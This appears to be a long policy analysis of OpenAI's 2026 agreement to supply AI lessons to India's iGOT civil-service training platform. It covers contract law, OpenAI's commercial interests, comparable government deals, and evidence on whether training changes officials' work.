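Indian courts decide whether the parties to a memorandum of understanding meant to be bound by looking at what they wrote and did, not just at the document's title. In *Kollipara Sriramulu v. T. Aswatha Narayana* (1968), a dispute over a property sale, the Supreme Court held that people can have a binding agreement even if they plan to sign a more formal contract later.

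Under the Indian Contract Act of 1872, an enforceable agreement generally needs *consideration*, meaning each side gives or promises something in return for what it gets. This doesn't have to be money, so OpenAI's promise to supply lessons in return for Karmayogi Bharat's promise to host them could be enough.

The bigger obstacle is that the Act makes an agreement void if its meaning is not certain and cannot be made certain. Suppose OpenAI supplied two short videos and Karmayogi Bharat complained that it had expected fourteen courses. If OpenAI agreed only to make "resources" available, a court would struggle to decide how many it owed. The complaint would be much stronger if a schedule to the agreement lists fourteen courses with delivery dates.

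An MoU can also be partly binding. Companies often state that the main plan creates no legal obligations but that the clauses on confidentiality, logo use and ownership of material do. OpenAI would have good reason to want such clauses, because its lessons will be hosted on a platform whose operator owns the intellectual property in anything it creates for the government. For example, if Karmayogi Bharat translates an OpenAI course into Tamil, both sides will want to know who owns the translation.

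Indian courts sometimes enforce a promise even without a complete contract. In *Motilal Padampat Sugar Mills*, a case from the late 1970s, Uttar Pradesh had assured a company that its new factory would be exempt from sales tax, then withdrew the assurance after the company had gone ahead. The Supreme Court held the state to its promise because the company had relied on it. A supplier that spent heavily on preparing courses for iGOT might try a similar argument if Karmayogi Bharat then refused to host them, but it would need to show that it had been given a clear promise.

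Neither party is likely to sue. Karmayogi Bharat would find it hard to prove a financial loss from not receiving free lessons, and OpenAI would gain little from taking a government-owned company to court in a country where it wants to do business. Parties keep to such an agreement mostly to protect their reputations and in the hope of further work, which are fairly weak incentives to deliver on time. There is little public evidence that OpenAI met several of its June 2025 promises, yet Karmayogi Bharat signed an agreement with the company 16 months later.

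The agreement also binds only the organisations that signed it. Karmayogi Bharat is a separate company, so its signature does not commit DoPT to include OpenAI's courses in appraisals, or a ministry to let its staff use ChatGPT. State governments also remain free to decide for themselves. Any of these bodies that later wanted to buy OpenAI's products would need a separate contract under its own purchasing rules.

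### The first six weeks

As of 5 December 2026, neither party appears to have announced an OpenAI lesson on iGOT under the agreement or published the agreement's text. Six weeks is not long for translating and checking courses, so the lack of a lesson is only weak evidence of delay. The DPI Academy had a course ready on the day it signed, but OpenAI's courses may need more technical work because the company had not yet released the packages that would let other learning systems run them.

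Karmayogi Bharat can be quite specific when it has a defined project to announce. A week before the OpenAI announcement, Hindustan Times' *Tribal affairs ministry, Karmayogi Bharat join hands to train 1.54 lakh volunteers* (2026) reported an agreement to build a dedicated training platform within iGOT for people who deliver tribal development programmes in villages. The headline gives the number of volunteers and the ministry responsible for them. There is no similar detail about OpenAI's lessons, which may mean that the parties agreed to work together before deciding exactly what to deliver.

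The two public developments since then concern the people and the platform more than the agreement. On 17 November Misra announced a new job as OpenAI's head of business development for India and South Asia, according to Rediff's *Pragya Misra To Lead OpenAI's Business Development In India* (2026). On 29 November Prime Minister Modi praised iGOT in his monthly radio programme, Mann Ki Baat, and mentioned employees who were studying AI or Indian Sign Language after 20 or 25 years in government service. Prokerala's *PM Modi highlights iGOT Karmayogi in 'Mann Ki Baat'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the platform had more than 7,000 courses in 17 Indian languages and more than three crore (30 million) app downloads.

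The platform had 5,600 courses in early August, so it had added at least 1,400 in under four months. Some of those could be OpenAI's, but the total doesn't show whether any are. Even if all fourteen Academy courses went onto iGOT at once, they would make up about 0.2% of the catalogue. An official looking for them would have to search by provider or wait for a recommendation.

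## OpenAI's interests, rival suppliers and similar deals with other governments

OpenAI has commercial reasons to supply iGOT with lessons, even for free. India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, and OpenAI wants more of them to pay. The Indian government gets new training for a very large workforce at little cost.

### OpenAI's business in India

OpenAI's first employee in India was Pragya Misra, hired in April 2024 to lead public policy and partnerships, according to Fortune (2024). The following year, OpenAI (2025) announced its first office in the country, in New Delhi. It planned to open two more during 2026, in Mumbai and Bengaluru. Both were still plans in early November, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场* (2026).

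The number of users grew much faster than the organisation. In late 2025 the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that 73 million people in India used ChatGPT every day, more than twice as many as in the United States, according to IANS's *OpenAI, Google, Perplexity go free in India to grow AI user base*. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) counted more than 100 million weekly users in India, then still its second-largest market. The two sources may differ on when India overtook the United States because Sensor Tower mainly tracks phone apps, while OpenAI can also count website users.

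By November India was also ChatGPT's largest market by OpenAI's measure, weekly users. Prabhjeet Singh, the company's managing director for India, said the number of users there had doubled since January. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), he gave neither a January figure nor a new total, so the doubling doesn't mean India has 200 million users. He also didn't say how many Indians pay for ChatGPT, but he described turning users into subscribers as a challenge.

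OpenAI attracted many of these users with low prices. In August 2025 it launched ChatGPT Go, a subscription for India at Rs 399 (under US$5) a month, and from 4 November it gave new users the first year free. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) called this a bid for a market of 1.4 billion people. Rivals did the same, Google with its Gemini chatbot through the phone company Jio and Perplexity with its AI search tool through Airtel, according to Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push*. The first free years of ChatGPT Go were due to end in November 2026, two weeks after the iGOT announcement, though no public evidence links the two.

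OpenAI can also earn money from people who never subscribe. In August 2026, it announced advertising for Indian users of its Free and Go plans (Gupta, 2026, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*). The company said that advertisers would not see users' chats and that no adverts would appear beside topics such as health or politics. If an iGOT lesson leads a railway clerk to open a free account and keep using it, OpenAI can show the clerk adverts.

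OpenAI has made offers to several other groups in India, and they differ from the one to government employees in an important way.

| Group | What OpenAI offered | When |
|---|---|---|
| General public | One free year of ChatGPT Go | From November 2025 |
| Teachers and students | About 500,000 ChatGPT licences, with training | Planned for the six months from August 2025 |
| Universities | More than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences, with training | From February 2026 |
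| Researchers | One free year of ChatGPT Plus | Applications from 20 November 2026 |
| Government employees | OpenAI Academy lessons on iGOT | Announced in October 2026 |

Government employees are the only group in the table for whom OpenAI has announced lessons but no software. The rules on office use may explain this. A university can decide to give its students ChatGPT, but Karmayogi Bharat can't authorise a ministry's staff to use it. *OpenAI offers 12 months of free ChatGPT Plus to researchers in India* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes the offer to researchers.

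The university partnerships offer a fuller package. They combine ChatGPT Edu accounts with help in getting started, advice for each subject and rules on responsible use, Free Press Journal reported. The first partners included the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi. *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reported that OpenAI's figure for Edu licences was still "more than 100,000" in September 2026. The company does not appear to have published how many of the 500,000 licences it planned in 2025 reached teachers and students.

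OpenAI's largest Indian partner is the Tata Group. Under the OpenAI for India programme, launched in February 2026, OpenAI became the first customer of a new data-centre business at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). It will start with 100 megawatts of capacity and may expand to 1 gigawatt. Tata also plans to give ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to hundreds of thousands of TCS employees. OpenAI says the data centres will let its models run inside India and meet the security requirements of "government workloads", so it clearly hopes for government customers.

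By a rough calculation, those customers may be worth more to OpenAI than individual officials. If 1% of iGOT's 17 million account holders subscribed to ChatGPT Go at its launch price, they would pay about 68 million rupees (less than US$850,000) a month. If ministries bought licences for a tenth of the 3 million central employees at US$15 each a month, the fee that OpenAI waives for American public bodies, they would pay US$4.5 million a month. Indian ministries would probably negotiate a lower price, but even at a third of that fee they would pay more than the individual subscribers.

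OpenAI's staffing also connects government relations with sales. *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company appointed Prabhjeet Singh, previously the head of Uber in India, to the role in June 2026. His job covers growth, partnerships and dealings with regulators, according to *OpenAI Hires Uber's Prabhjeet Singh as India MD* (2026). Misra spoke for OpenAI about the iGOT agreement in October and moved from policy work to head business development 27 days later. Rediff reports that her new job centres on partnerships that help businesses adopt AI. Her move means that someone who knows the government's training officials well is now responsible for finding business, though it doesn't show that OpenAI meant the agreement as a sales effort.

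### What the government gains

Officials have cited wider access to technology as a reason for working with OpenAI, besides the practical skills that Karmayogi Bharat's chief executive stressed. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the June 2025 agreement a step towards "democratising access to knowledge and technology", News Arena India reported.

The agreement appeals to both sides partly because of its scale. A million more people can watch an existing online lesson at almost no extra cost, whereas classroom training needs more rooms and teachers.

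Free lessons let Karmayogi Bharat spend more of its modest budget on things companies have less reason to give away, such as courses on Indian purchasing rules, though no official appears to have mentioned money.

The government also needs training that keeps up with the technology, unlike the Google Bard lesson that Delhi was still recommending in August 2026. OpenAI knows about changes to ChatGPT before any university does and has its own reasons to update its lessons, but it has less incentive to cover ChatGPT's weaknesses or cheaper alternatives.

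In return, Karmayogi Bharat gives OpenAI an audience and the appearance of government approval. Many officials will assume that the government approves of a product if they learn to use it on its training platform. They could be wrong, since a ministry may forbid staff to use ChatGPT for most of their work. A short notice at the start of each lesson telling learners to check their ministry's rules would make this mistake less likely.

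### Courses from Microsoft and other suppliers

Another American technology company, Microsoft, supplied courses to iGOT before OpenAI's agreement. By 8 November 2024 officials had enrolled in Microsoft's courses about 10.97 lakh (1.1 million) times and completed them 7.13 lakh times, according to the Capacity Building Commission's *Courses facilitated by CBC*. The commission (CBC) helped bring these and other courses to the platform.

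| Group of courses | Enrolments (lakh) | Completions (lakh) | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging technologies | 6.15 | 5.23 | 85% |
| DAKSHTA, a general skills collection | 24.34 | 15.83 | 65% |
| Microsoft | 10.97 | 7.13 | 65% |
| Introductions to particular ministries | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| Other | 18.64 | 10.22 | 55% |

Microsoft accounted for 18% of enrolments in these courses and about 4% of all enrolments on iGOT at the time. Total enrolments in its courses reached 3.1 lakh in the first year and had more than tripled by November 2024. This growth came before courses counted towards appraisals, when the platform had fewer than a third of its present users. OpenAI's lessons could therefore reach a million enrolments much sooner, even if they are no better than Microsoft's.

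Completion rates may fall as the audience grows. In November 2024, officials were completing 85% of the emerging-technology courses they started in the CBC's collection. By August 2026, the completion rate for all AI and emerging-technology courses on iGOT was 46%. The two figures cover different courses, and many of the later enrolments were recent. Even so, OpenAI's training could easily attract many enrolments but only a modest number of completions.

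Microsoft renewed its agreement with the Capacity Building Commission rather than with Karmayogi Bharat, so a supplier can reach iGOT through either body. This makes it slightly less likely that OpenAI needed its October agreement only because Karmayogi Bharat requires one from every supplier.

The Microsoft courses are a useful precedent because they combine general subjects with product training. However, an official who learns to summarise letters with ChatGPT may have to wait for permission to do so at work, whereas one who learns a new Excel function can probably use it the next day, because spreadsheets are ordinary office software.

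Indian organisations supply courses too. The Mumbai-based AI company Fractal made one of the introductory AI courses with Karmayogi Bharat. Artha Global and the eGov Foundation supply courses through the DPI Academy, under the academy's July 2025 agreement. It is not public whether Fractal has a similar agreement or was paid.

Neither Google nor Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, appears to have announced an agreement with Karmayogi Bharat, although a small one could have gone unreported. Google's largest recent training offer in India is for specialists. In July 2026 it launched a free 56-hour curriculum on building and adapting language models, with partners including the Indian Institute of Science, according to Prokerala's *Google launches new AI tools, partnerships to support India's AI ecosystem* (2026).

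Anthropic has opened an office in Bengaluru, and India's statistics ministry uses a technical standard that Anthropic created. The ministry used it to set up a service that lets AI programs look up official figures directly. A chatbot asked for the latest inflation rate, for example, could fetch it from the ministry's data. Because the standard is open, the service can work with other companies' models as well as Anthropic's Claude.

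Some Indian AI companies are signing training agreements with state governments. In November 2026 Gnani AI agreed with Karnataka to train 1,000 students in voice AI and AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *Gnani AI signs MoU with Karnataka govt* (2026). The students will also get Gnani's models, development tools and computing power. The agreement covers far fewer people than use iGOT, but Gnani has said how many people it will train and what they will receive, which OpenAI and Karmayogi Bharat have not done.

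### Deals with other governments

Elsewhere OpenAI has agreed to provide governments with much more than lessons.

| Government | What the arrangement includes | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| India, October 2026 | Training | Announcement only |
| United States, 2025 and 2026 | Discounted software, with training | Prices |
| United Kingdom, July 2025 | Plans to explore AI in public services | Full text of the memorandum |
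| Singapore | An AI laboratory, training, and wider access to AI | Amount of OpenAI's commitment |
| Abu Dhabi, November 2026 | AI in public services, energy and investment | Summary of each agreement |

The American arrangement is mainly about software. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal executive agencies for US$1 per agency for a year. Anthropic and Google made similar offers within weeks, so agencies could try several products. OpenAI's half-price offer followed in September 2026, after the introductory year ended. That same month, *Trump Admin Partners With OpenAI For Advanced Models* (Kumar, 2026) reported a major move by the Trump administration to bring AI tools into government.

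Even at half price, an agency whose staff now use ChatGPT every day will pay far more than a dollar. Training has a clear purpose in this arrangement because officials can use what they learn in an account their agency has approved. It also encourages usage, which is what the agency pays for.

In July 2025 the British government signed a memorandum with OpenAI, which is voluntary and not legally binding, and published it in full. The two sides agreed to look for uses of AI in areas such as justice, security and education, and to exchange technical information with the government's AI Security Institute. They did not commit to any particular product. Three months later OpenAI announced an agreement with the Ministry of Justice to give ChatGPT Enterprise to about 2,500 civil servants. A loosely worded memorandum can therefore come before a purchase, although the ministry had also tested the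 product first.

In its memorandum with Singapore, OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to an initiative called OpenAI for Singapore, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The initiative centres on a laboratory for applying AI to practical problems. The memorandum also covers training and making AI available to citizens, companies and the public sector. Singapore's government can later compare OpenAI's spending with the published amount. Karmayogi Bharat's critics will be able to do the same only if its agreement contains similar figures and someone releases them.

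Abu Dhabi has gone furthest in using OpenAI's technology for government work itself. It announced four agreements involving OpenAI at the start of November 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026):

- **Public services:** The government and OpenAI are converting selected regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that AI can help officials check applications.
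- **Energy:** The state oil company will use OpenAI's models on computers located in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).
- **Investment:** The state investor Mubadala will use AI to find opportunities and assess risks.
- **Wider use:** OpenAI and the local company Inception42 will spend five years expanding the use of AI in the UAE's government, businesses and education.

Abu Dhabi says the first of these is a step towards a fully "AI-native" government, but so far it has one pilot, on food imports. If a company applies to import frozen chicken, for example, the AI can compare the application with the food-safety rules and show the official which regulation each part of its assessment relies on. The official can then check the assessment against the regulations before making the decision. Being able to check sources this way would have helped the Indian tax officers who cited judgments that did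 not exist.

India's October agreement is by far the most limited of the five, and that has advantages. Lessons can't wrongly reject an import application, and they can't expose a citizen's file unless learners put real files into the exercises. A government can also drop a free course more easily than a system its offices depend on. But officials may learn skills they can't yet use.

### Objections and replies

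No prominent critic appears to have written about the October 2026 agreement. The criticisms below are of comparable deals and apply to this one to different degrees.

One objection is that free training is really marketing. In November 2025, Tarun Pathak of the market research firm Counterpoint Research said OpenAI and its rivals were offering free chatbot plans to "get Indians hooked" on generative AI before asking them to pay, according to the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians*. OpenAI itself described its free year of ChatGPT Go as part of the same "India-first" effort as its training programme, OpenAI Academy, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Offers Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Access in India Starting November 4*.

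OpenAI says it wants more people to benefit from AI. Misra called the free year part of a "continued India-first commitment" to make the tools more accessible, according to Khaleej Times. OpenAI may also want to win customers, and a lesson that does so may still teach something useful. Karmayogi Bharat's reviewers could make the lessons less promotional by changing the exercises. For example, officials could summarise the same invented complaint with ChatGPT and with an Indian assistant such as Indus, then look for mistakes in both summaries.

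A related worry is that officials will come to depend on one product. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, has long argued that companies give schools free copies of their programs to make pupils dependent on the software. In its competency framework, India's IT ministry raised a similar concern about buying AI systems.

The reply is that iGOT offers AI courses from many suppliers and that basic skills transfer easily to other chatbots. This is convincing for an introductory course like AI Foundations, but less so for Agents and Workflows, in which learners build routines inside ChatGPT Work. An office that relied on twenty such routines would have to rebuild and test them before changing supplier.

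Foreign control is a more serious concern for software than for lessons, because a ministry that lost an OpenAI course would only have to find another one. In July 2025, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Nayara objected that it had lost access to its own data and to tools it had paid for. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. A ministry that ran its daily work on ChatGPT could face the same problem.

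Critics also worry about data. Martha Dark of the British campaign group Foxglove said the public data held by the UK government would be of great commercial value to OpenAI for training future models. Analysts told Reuters that free plans would help AI companies gain from India's linguistic diversity, Khaleej Times reported. Companies can learn from how people write in languages with relatively little text online.

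OpenAI assures organisations that it doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, and that its data centres with Tata will let its models run in India. Neither assurance helps much when an official practises in a free personal account. Lessons that run entirely inside iGOT, with invented examples, would avoid most of the problem.

The last objection concerns competition. Nothing public shows that Karmayogi Bharat invited other companies to offer similar lessons before signing with OpenAI. The public terms do not make OpenAI the only supplier, and the usual defence would be that free, non-exclusive lessons take nothing from rivals, who can offer their own. But officials have limited time, and a place on the recommended list for a learning week can bring hundreds of thousands of learners. Smaller Indian companies may also be unable to give courses away for as long as OpenAI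 can. Karmayogi Bharat could answer much of this objection by publishing the terms it gave OpenAI and offering them to any supplier whose courses pass the same review.

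## Evidence on whether such training changes how officials work

Karmayogi Bharat and OpenAI hope that AI training will lead to better results for the public. But a clerk in a pensions office could finish a course on writing with AI and learn little, learn a good deal but never use AI at work, or use it every day while pensioners wait as long as before. Course completion, learning, use at work and results for the public each require different evidence, and iGOT publishes little beyond completion data, which is the easiest to collect.

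| Outcome | What would show it | What iGOT publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a course | The platform's own records | Completions |
| Knowing more | Test scores before and after, compared with people who had no training | A pass rate for one test, with no scores from before |
| Using AI at work | Records from approved AI tools, or a survey | Nothing |
| Serving the public better | Waiting times, mistakes and appeals | Nothing |

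### What India has measured

Course completions, ratings and test scores do not show whether officials work differently after training. In April 2026 the Capacity Building Commission, which plans the training, published the *Karmayogi Quality Framework*, a set of standards for iGOT courses. The commission writes that a completion shows only that a learner reached the end of a course, a good rating only that the learner did not actively dislike it, and a test score only that the learner could recall what it had just taught.

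The framework draws on the Kirkpatrick model, a common method of evaluating training. Its four levels are how learners react, what they learn, whether they behave differently at work, and what the organisation gains. The commission says most training systems stop at the second level, and it wants iGOT to reach the fourth.

It plans to do this in stages. Learners will have to give feedback to get their certificate, which should produce a 100% response rate, though officials can complete the form without thinking about their answers. Three to six months later, colleagues and supervisors will assess whether the new skill is visible in the learner's work. The commission will then combine the results for each course every quarter.

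The supervisors' assessments would give iGOT regular evidence about behaviour, but without a comparison group. A supervisor who knows that a clerk has taken an AI course may credit the course with an improvement that came from experience or a quieter month. The assessments would also add a lot of work, since checking even one in a hundred of the 3.35 crore completions of AI and technology courses would require 335,000 of them.

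Under the commission's timetable, behaviour tracking starts three to six months into the rollout. If the rollout began when the framework came out, tracking should have started by October 2026, but no results appear to be public.

The framework also has rules that could affect OpenAI's lessons. Every course needs a declaration, approved by Karmayogi Bharat, that names the decisions at work the course will improve and the mistakes officials commonly make. The commission also wants Indian examples, and versions in at least Hindi and English. The declaration would be hard to write for a general course such as AI Foundations as it stands. A version for pensions offices could meet the requirement by teaching clerks to decide whether an AI-written summary is accurate enough to pass on. It isn't public whether the commission will apply these rules to ready-made courses from outside suppliers.

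A course with a completion rate below 60% is supposed to get an automatic review. The average for iGOT's AI and technology courses was 46% in August, so many of them should qualify for review. A supplier could raise a course's completion rate by making it more useful or just shorter.

No public evaluation of iGOT appears to have measured whether officials' work improved, although the World Bank's loan was partly meant to pay for evaluation. The nearest official study covers a different programme, Training for All, through which DoPT pays for courses at state training institutes. The Indian Institute of Public Administration's *Third Party Evaluation Study and Impact Assessment of the "Training for All (TFA)" Scheme* used interviews, surveys and visits to eight institutes, and found that six had not formally assessed what training officials needed. Only the institute in Bhopal reported high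 use of iGOT.

The institute recommended continuing the scheme. It also urged the training institutes to check afterwards whether courses had improved departments' performance, which suggests that they weren't already doing so. Interviews with trainers and trainees can reveal outdated lessons or a lack of computers, but they can't show how the same officials would have worked without the training.

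### Finishing a free AI course

India's skills ministry runs free online AI courses, mainly for students and teachers, under a programme called Skilling for AI Readiness (SOAR). It launched the first four in July 2025. When the ministry reported to parliament, about 29,800 of the 2.3 lakh (230,000) people who had enrolled, or 13%, had earned a certificate, according to Telecomlive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt's AI courses certified*. IMPRI, an Indian research institute, dates the figures to March 2026. That month KNN India's *AI Skilling Gains Momentum As SOAR Enrolment Crosses 1.9 Lakh Mark* (2026) gave a lower enrolment of 1,90,274, but that figure covers students, so the larger one may include teachers.

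Ministry officials said the completion rate was normal for free online courses, where 5% to 15% of learners typically finish. Enrolling takes a minute and costs nothing, so many people sign up out of curiosity.

The rate has since risen to about 19%. By August 2026, more than 5.17 lakh people had enrolled and over 1 lakh had earned a certificate, according to *AI joins India's Skills Mission* (Narayan, 2026). The programme had grown from four courses to 50 qualifications by then, so the increase may reflect different courses or learners. Some people who enrolled before March also probably finished later.

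iGOT's rates are much higher, partly because many of its learners have to finish their courses for the annual appraisal. Even a bored official has a reason to reach the end. Compulsion therefore changes the meaning of the number. A high completion rate among volunteers suggests that they found a course worth their time, whereas among people who have to take it, the same rate may only show that the reminders worked.

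A SOAR certificate also involves an assessment, so the better comparison is with iGOT's Comprehensive Assessment, which about 18% of central employees had completed by early April 2026. On that measure, compulsory training did only slightly better than SOAR, although the two figures cover different groups of people.

### Knowing more about AI

Pass rates don't show how much officials learned, because some could have passed before the course. Measuring what they learned requires comparing people who took a course with similar people who did not.

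The British government used a control group to evaluate its Evaluation Academy, which prepares civil servants to teach their colleagues how to evaluate policies. The UK Government's *Evaluation Academy Final Evaluation Report* found that participants' confidence in delivering the training rose by about one point on a five-point scale compared with the control group. They also scored higher on a knowledge test, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The evaluators attributed this to participants already knowing the subject fairly well.

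The British result shows why a survey of learners' confidence would be a poor way to judge OpenAI's lessons. An official who feels ready to use ChatGPT may still be unable to spot a made-up court judgment. However, a beginner in India has more to learn than a British evaluation specialist, so an introductory AI course on iGOT may well teach more.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment that randomly divided 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants into three groups. One worked without AI, another used OpenAI's GPT-4, and the third used GPT-4 after brief training in writing prompts. On tasks that suited the model, the trained group did slightly better than the untrained GPT-4 users. On a business problem for which the model tended to give a convincing wrong answer, about 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared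 with 70% of those with AI alone and 60% of those with AI and training.

The training may have made consultants trust the model more without making them better at catching its errors. AI models have improved a great deal since 2023 and would probably solve the problem the consultants were given. But training could still have this effect wherever a model makes mistakes that sound right, and the Indian tax and customs orders that cited non-existent cases suggest that officials encounter such mistakes. The test at the end of an AI course should therefore ask learners to find errors in an AI answer.

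### Six hours of training in Ghana

The best evidence that training can change office work comes from a trial in Ghana's civil service. The trial did not involve AI, but it tracked the work of mid-level officials in central ministries after the course.

Officials in Ghana have to attend a two-week course every few years to qualify for promotion, so almost all of them do. Senior officials had complained that its sessions on productivity were too abstract. *Training for Productivity* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017), the registration of a trial there, describes a replacement made up of three two-hour sessions. Participants learned to break a problem into its causes, role-played colleagues' reactions, and wrote a plan for an improvement in their own division.

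The researchers assigned officials at random to the old sessions or the new ones. They also chose some divisions at random to attend a day of similar training as a team. According to preliminary slides by Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2019), in *Experimental Evidence from Ghana's Civil Service*, the numbers were:

| | No team training | Team training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sessions | 83 | 63 | 146 |
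| Old sessions | 189 | 112 | 301 |
| Neither, but colleagues attended | – | 561 | 561 |

Officials learned from both versions. Scores on the standard material rose by 0.7 standard deviations, enough to move an average official above about three-quarters of the group's earlier scores. The new sessions raised scores on the expanded material by a further 0.4 standard deviations.

To see whether work had changed, the researchers then audited randomly chosen office files, surveyed about 3,000 civil servants and tracked whether divisions completed their tasks. The World Bank's *Evidence Based Training for Civil Servants* reports that the new training improved how officials handled files and made teams more likely to finish what they had started. *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies* (Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of the study, found that individual training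 made officials more likely to raise new ideas, and that this improved administration and public services. The effects were visible 6 to 18 months after the training.

Training whole divisions together worked much less well than training individuals, although the head of the civil service had expected the opposite. An earlier version of the study, *Can training improve organisational culture?* by Azulai, Rasul and colleagues, found that all of the benefit came from individual training. Imran Rasul explained in an interview with Singh (2026), *Imran Rasul On The Economics Of Poverty Alleviation*, that people who trained alone came up with small changes they could make themselves. One ministry, for example, required several approvals to book a meeting room, while a neighbouring one had a sign-up sheet on the door. Officials who trained with their colleagues, he said, fell back on complaints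 that everyone already shared, such as the size of the budget.

This is encouraging for iGOT, since six hours is about as long as three or four of its AI courses. But unlike people who watch a video, the Ghanaian participants left with a written plan for their own office, and interviewers asked them about it when they came up for promotion. India's appraisal rule requires neither a plan nor a follow-up. A ministry could copy the Ghanaian approach by asking each learner to name one weekly task to try with an approved AI tool and having the supervisor ask about it three months later.

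*Innovation, voice, and hierarchy in the public sector* examined 744 innovation plans and 51 interviews from the same civil service. It found that most officials had useful ideas for improving their work, and that hostility from supervisors was by far the biggest obstacle to raising them. An Indian clerk who learns a quicker way to summarise complaints on an AI course may face the same hostility, and a supervisor who objects may be right that the rules forbid it.

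Only 146 people attended the trial's new sessions, and the 2019 slides report no improvement in the overall quality of management. The participants were professionals in the capital, not teachers or police officers. They learned in a classroom, so the trial can't show whether lessons on a phone would work as well.

Research on the police suggests that frontline staff can benefit from training too, though less reliably. Serra and co-authors tested ethics training for Ghanaian traffic officers and found that their values and attitudes to citizens were still better 20 months later. Records from some districts also suggested that the officers behaved better on the road, but only in the short run. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, an experiment found that training improved police officers' "soft skills" but not their bureaucratic processes, according to Rasul and colleagues' summary.

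### Using AI at work

Nobody knows how many Indian officials use AI, let alone how many started because of a course. The personnel ministry kept no such data in 2025, and the reports of informal use in several ministries don't come from a survey.

Course completions suggest interest in AI training, at least among senior staff. According to the Capacity Building Commission, "ChatGPT and Generative AI tools for Government Officials" was the fifth most completed course among both Group A and Group B employees during the learning week of October 2024. The top five courses for Group C, the clerical and operating staff, were mostly about railway rules. The ChatGPT course did not reach the overall top ten because Group C completed more than four times as many courses as the other two groups combined.

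Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, surveyed 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that ChatGPT could affect. They told a random selection how much time experts thought it could save on the workers' own tasks. This changed the workers' beliefs and intentions but had little effect on whether they took up the tool. Workers often named employer restrictions and a need for training as obstacles.

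Indian officials face both obstacles, and a course removes only one of them. In ministries that restrict ChatGPT, even excellent lessons might barely increase its use at work, or might increase use that breaks the rules. A survey after the training should cover which tool officials used and for what. If they are answering to a ministry, their responses would need to be anonymous, since few officials will tell their employer that they have pasted an internal file into a personal account.

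### Time saved, reported and measured

Governments elsewhere have given staff an AI assistant and studied the results, without testing whether training leads officials to use one. Their trials mostly show the value of the tool rather than of training, but they suggest how much trained officials might gain if they are allowed to use it.

From October to December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs. The Government Digital Service reported in its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. In Pennsylvania, 175 state employees tried ChatGPT during 2024 and reported saving an average of 95 minutes on each day they used it, according to the state's 2025 evaluation. The Pennsylvania figure is higher partly because it leaves out days when employees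 did not use ChatGPT.

Both numbers are users' own estimates. Britain's Department for Business and Trade, which tested Copilot with 1,000 licences over the same three months, also watched some staff do set tasks with and without it. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better, and wrote emails slightly faster. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse, and they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. Although 72% of users were satisfied, the department found no firm evidence that the time they saved had made it more productive. Few people did the observed tasks, and the individual results are probably out of date because today's assistants are much better at spreadsheets than those of 2024, but the gap between what users felt and what the department could measure is harder to dismiss.

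Such a gap can arise when, for example, a clerk drafts a reply with AI in 10 minutes instead of 30 and reports saving 20. She leaves out the 12 minutes she then spends checking it because she thinks of that as a separate job. If her supervisor spends another 10 minutes correcting a wrong deadline, the office has lost two minutes overall. Even if the draft needs no corrections, the citizen may notice no difference if the reply then waits a week for a signature.

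People also misjudge how fast they work. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Newer tools may well save time, but that doesn't make people's estimates of their own speed more reliable.

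### A test that iGOT could run

Karmayogi Bharat could find out whether an AI course improves public services by introducing it to districts in a random order. Suppose several states with a total of 200 districts agree to take part and enrol the offices that answer citizens' complaints. Every office first gets the same approved AI assistant, so that officials can lawfully practise what they learn and any difference in results comes from the course. Karmayogi Bharat then randomly divides the districts into four groups of 50. One group starts the course in January, and another joins every three months until all four have it.

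Every district eventually gets the training, so the plan is easier to defend than one that denies it to some officials. Until then, the districts still waiting show what would have happened without it. Officials there could still find the course in iGOT's catalogue, so Karmayogi Bharat would have to control who is assigned the course and reminded about it, rather than who can open it. For the same reason, researchers should compare whole districts, including officials who never start the course. Comparing only those who finish with everyone else would mix up the effect of the course with the habits of keen employees. Comparing whole districts also captures learning that spreads between colleagues. Rogger reports in *Building leaders and coalitions* that in Ghana a single trained official improved conditions for colleagues too.

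The main outcome could be the number of days between a citizen's complaint and the final reply, which government complaint portals already record. With invented figures, the result after six months might look like this:

| | Before | After six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 districts with the course | 20 days | 17 days | 3 days faster |
| 100 districts still waiting | 20 days | 19 days | 1 day faster |

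Replies became a day faster even without the course, perhaps because of the new assistant, so the course itself accounts for two days.

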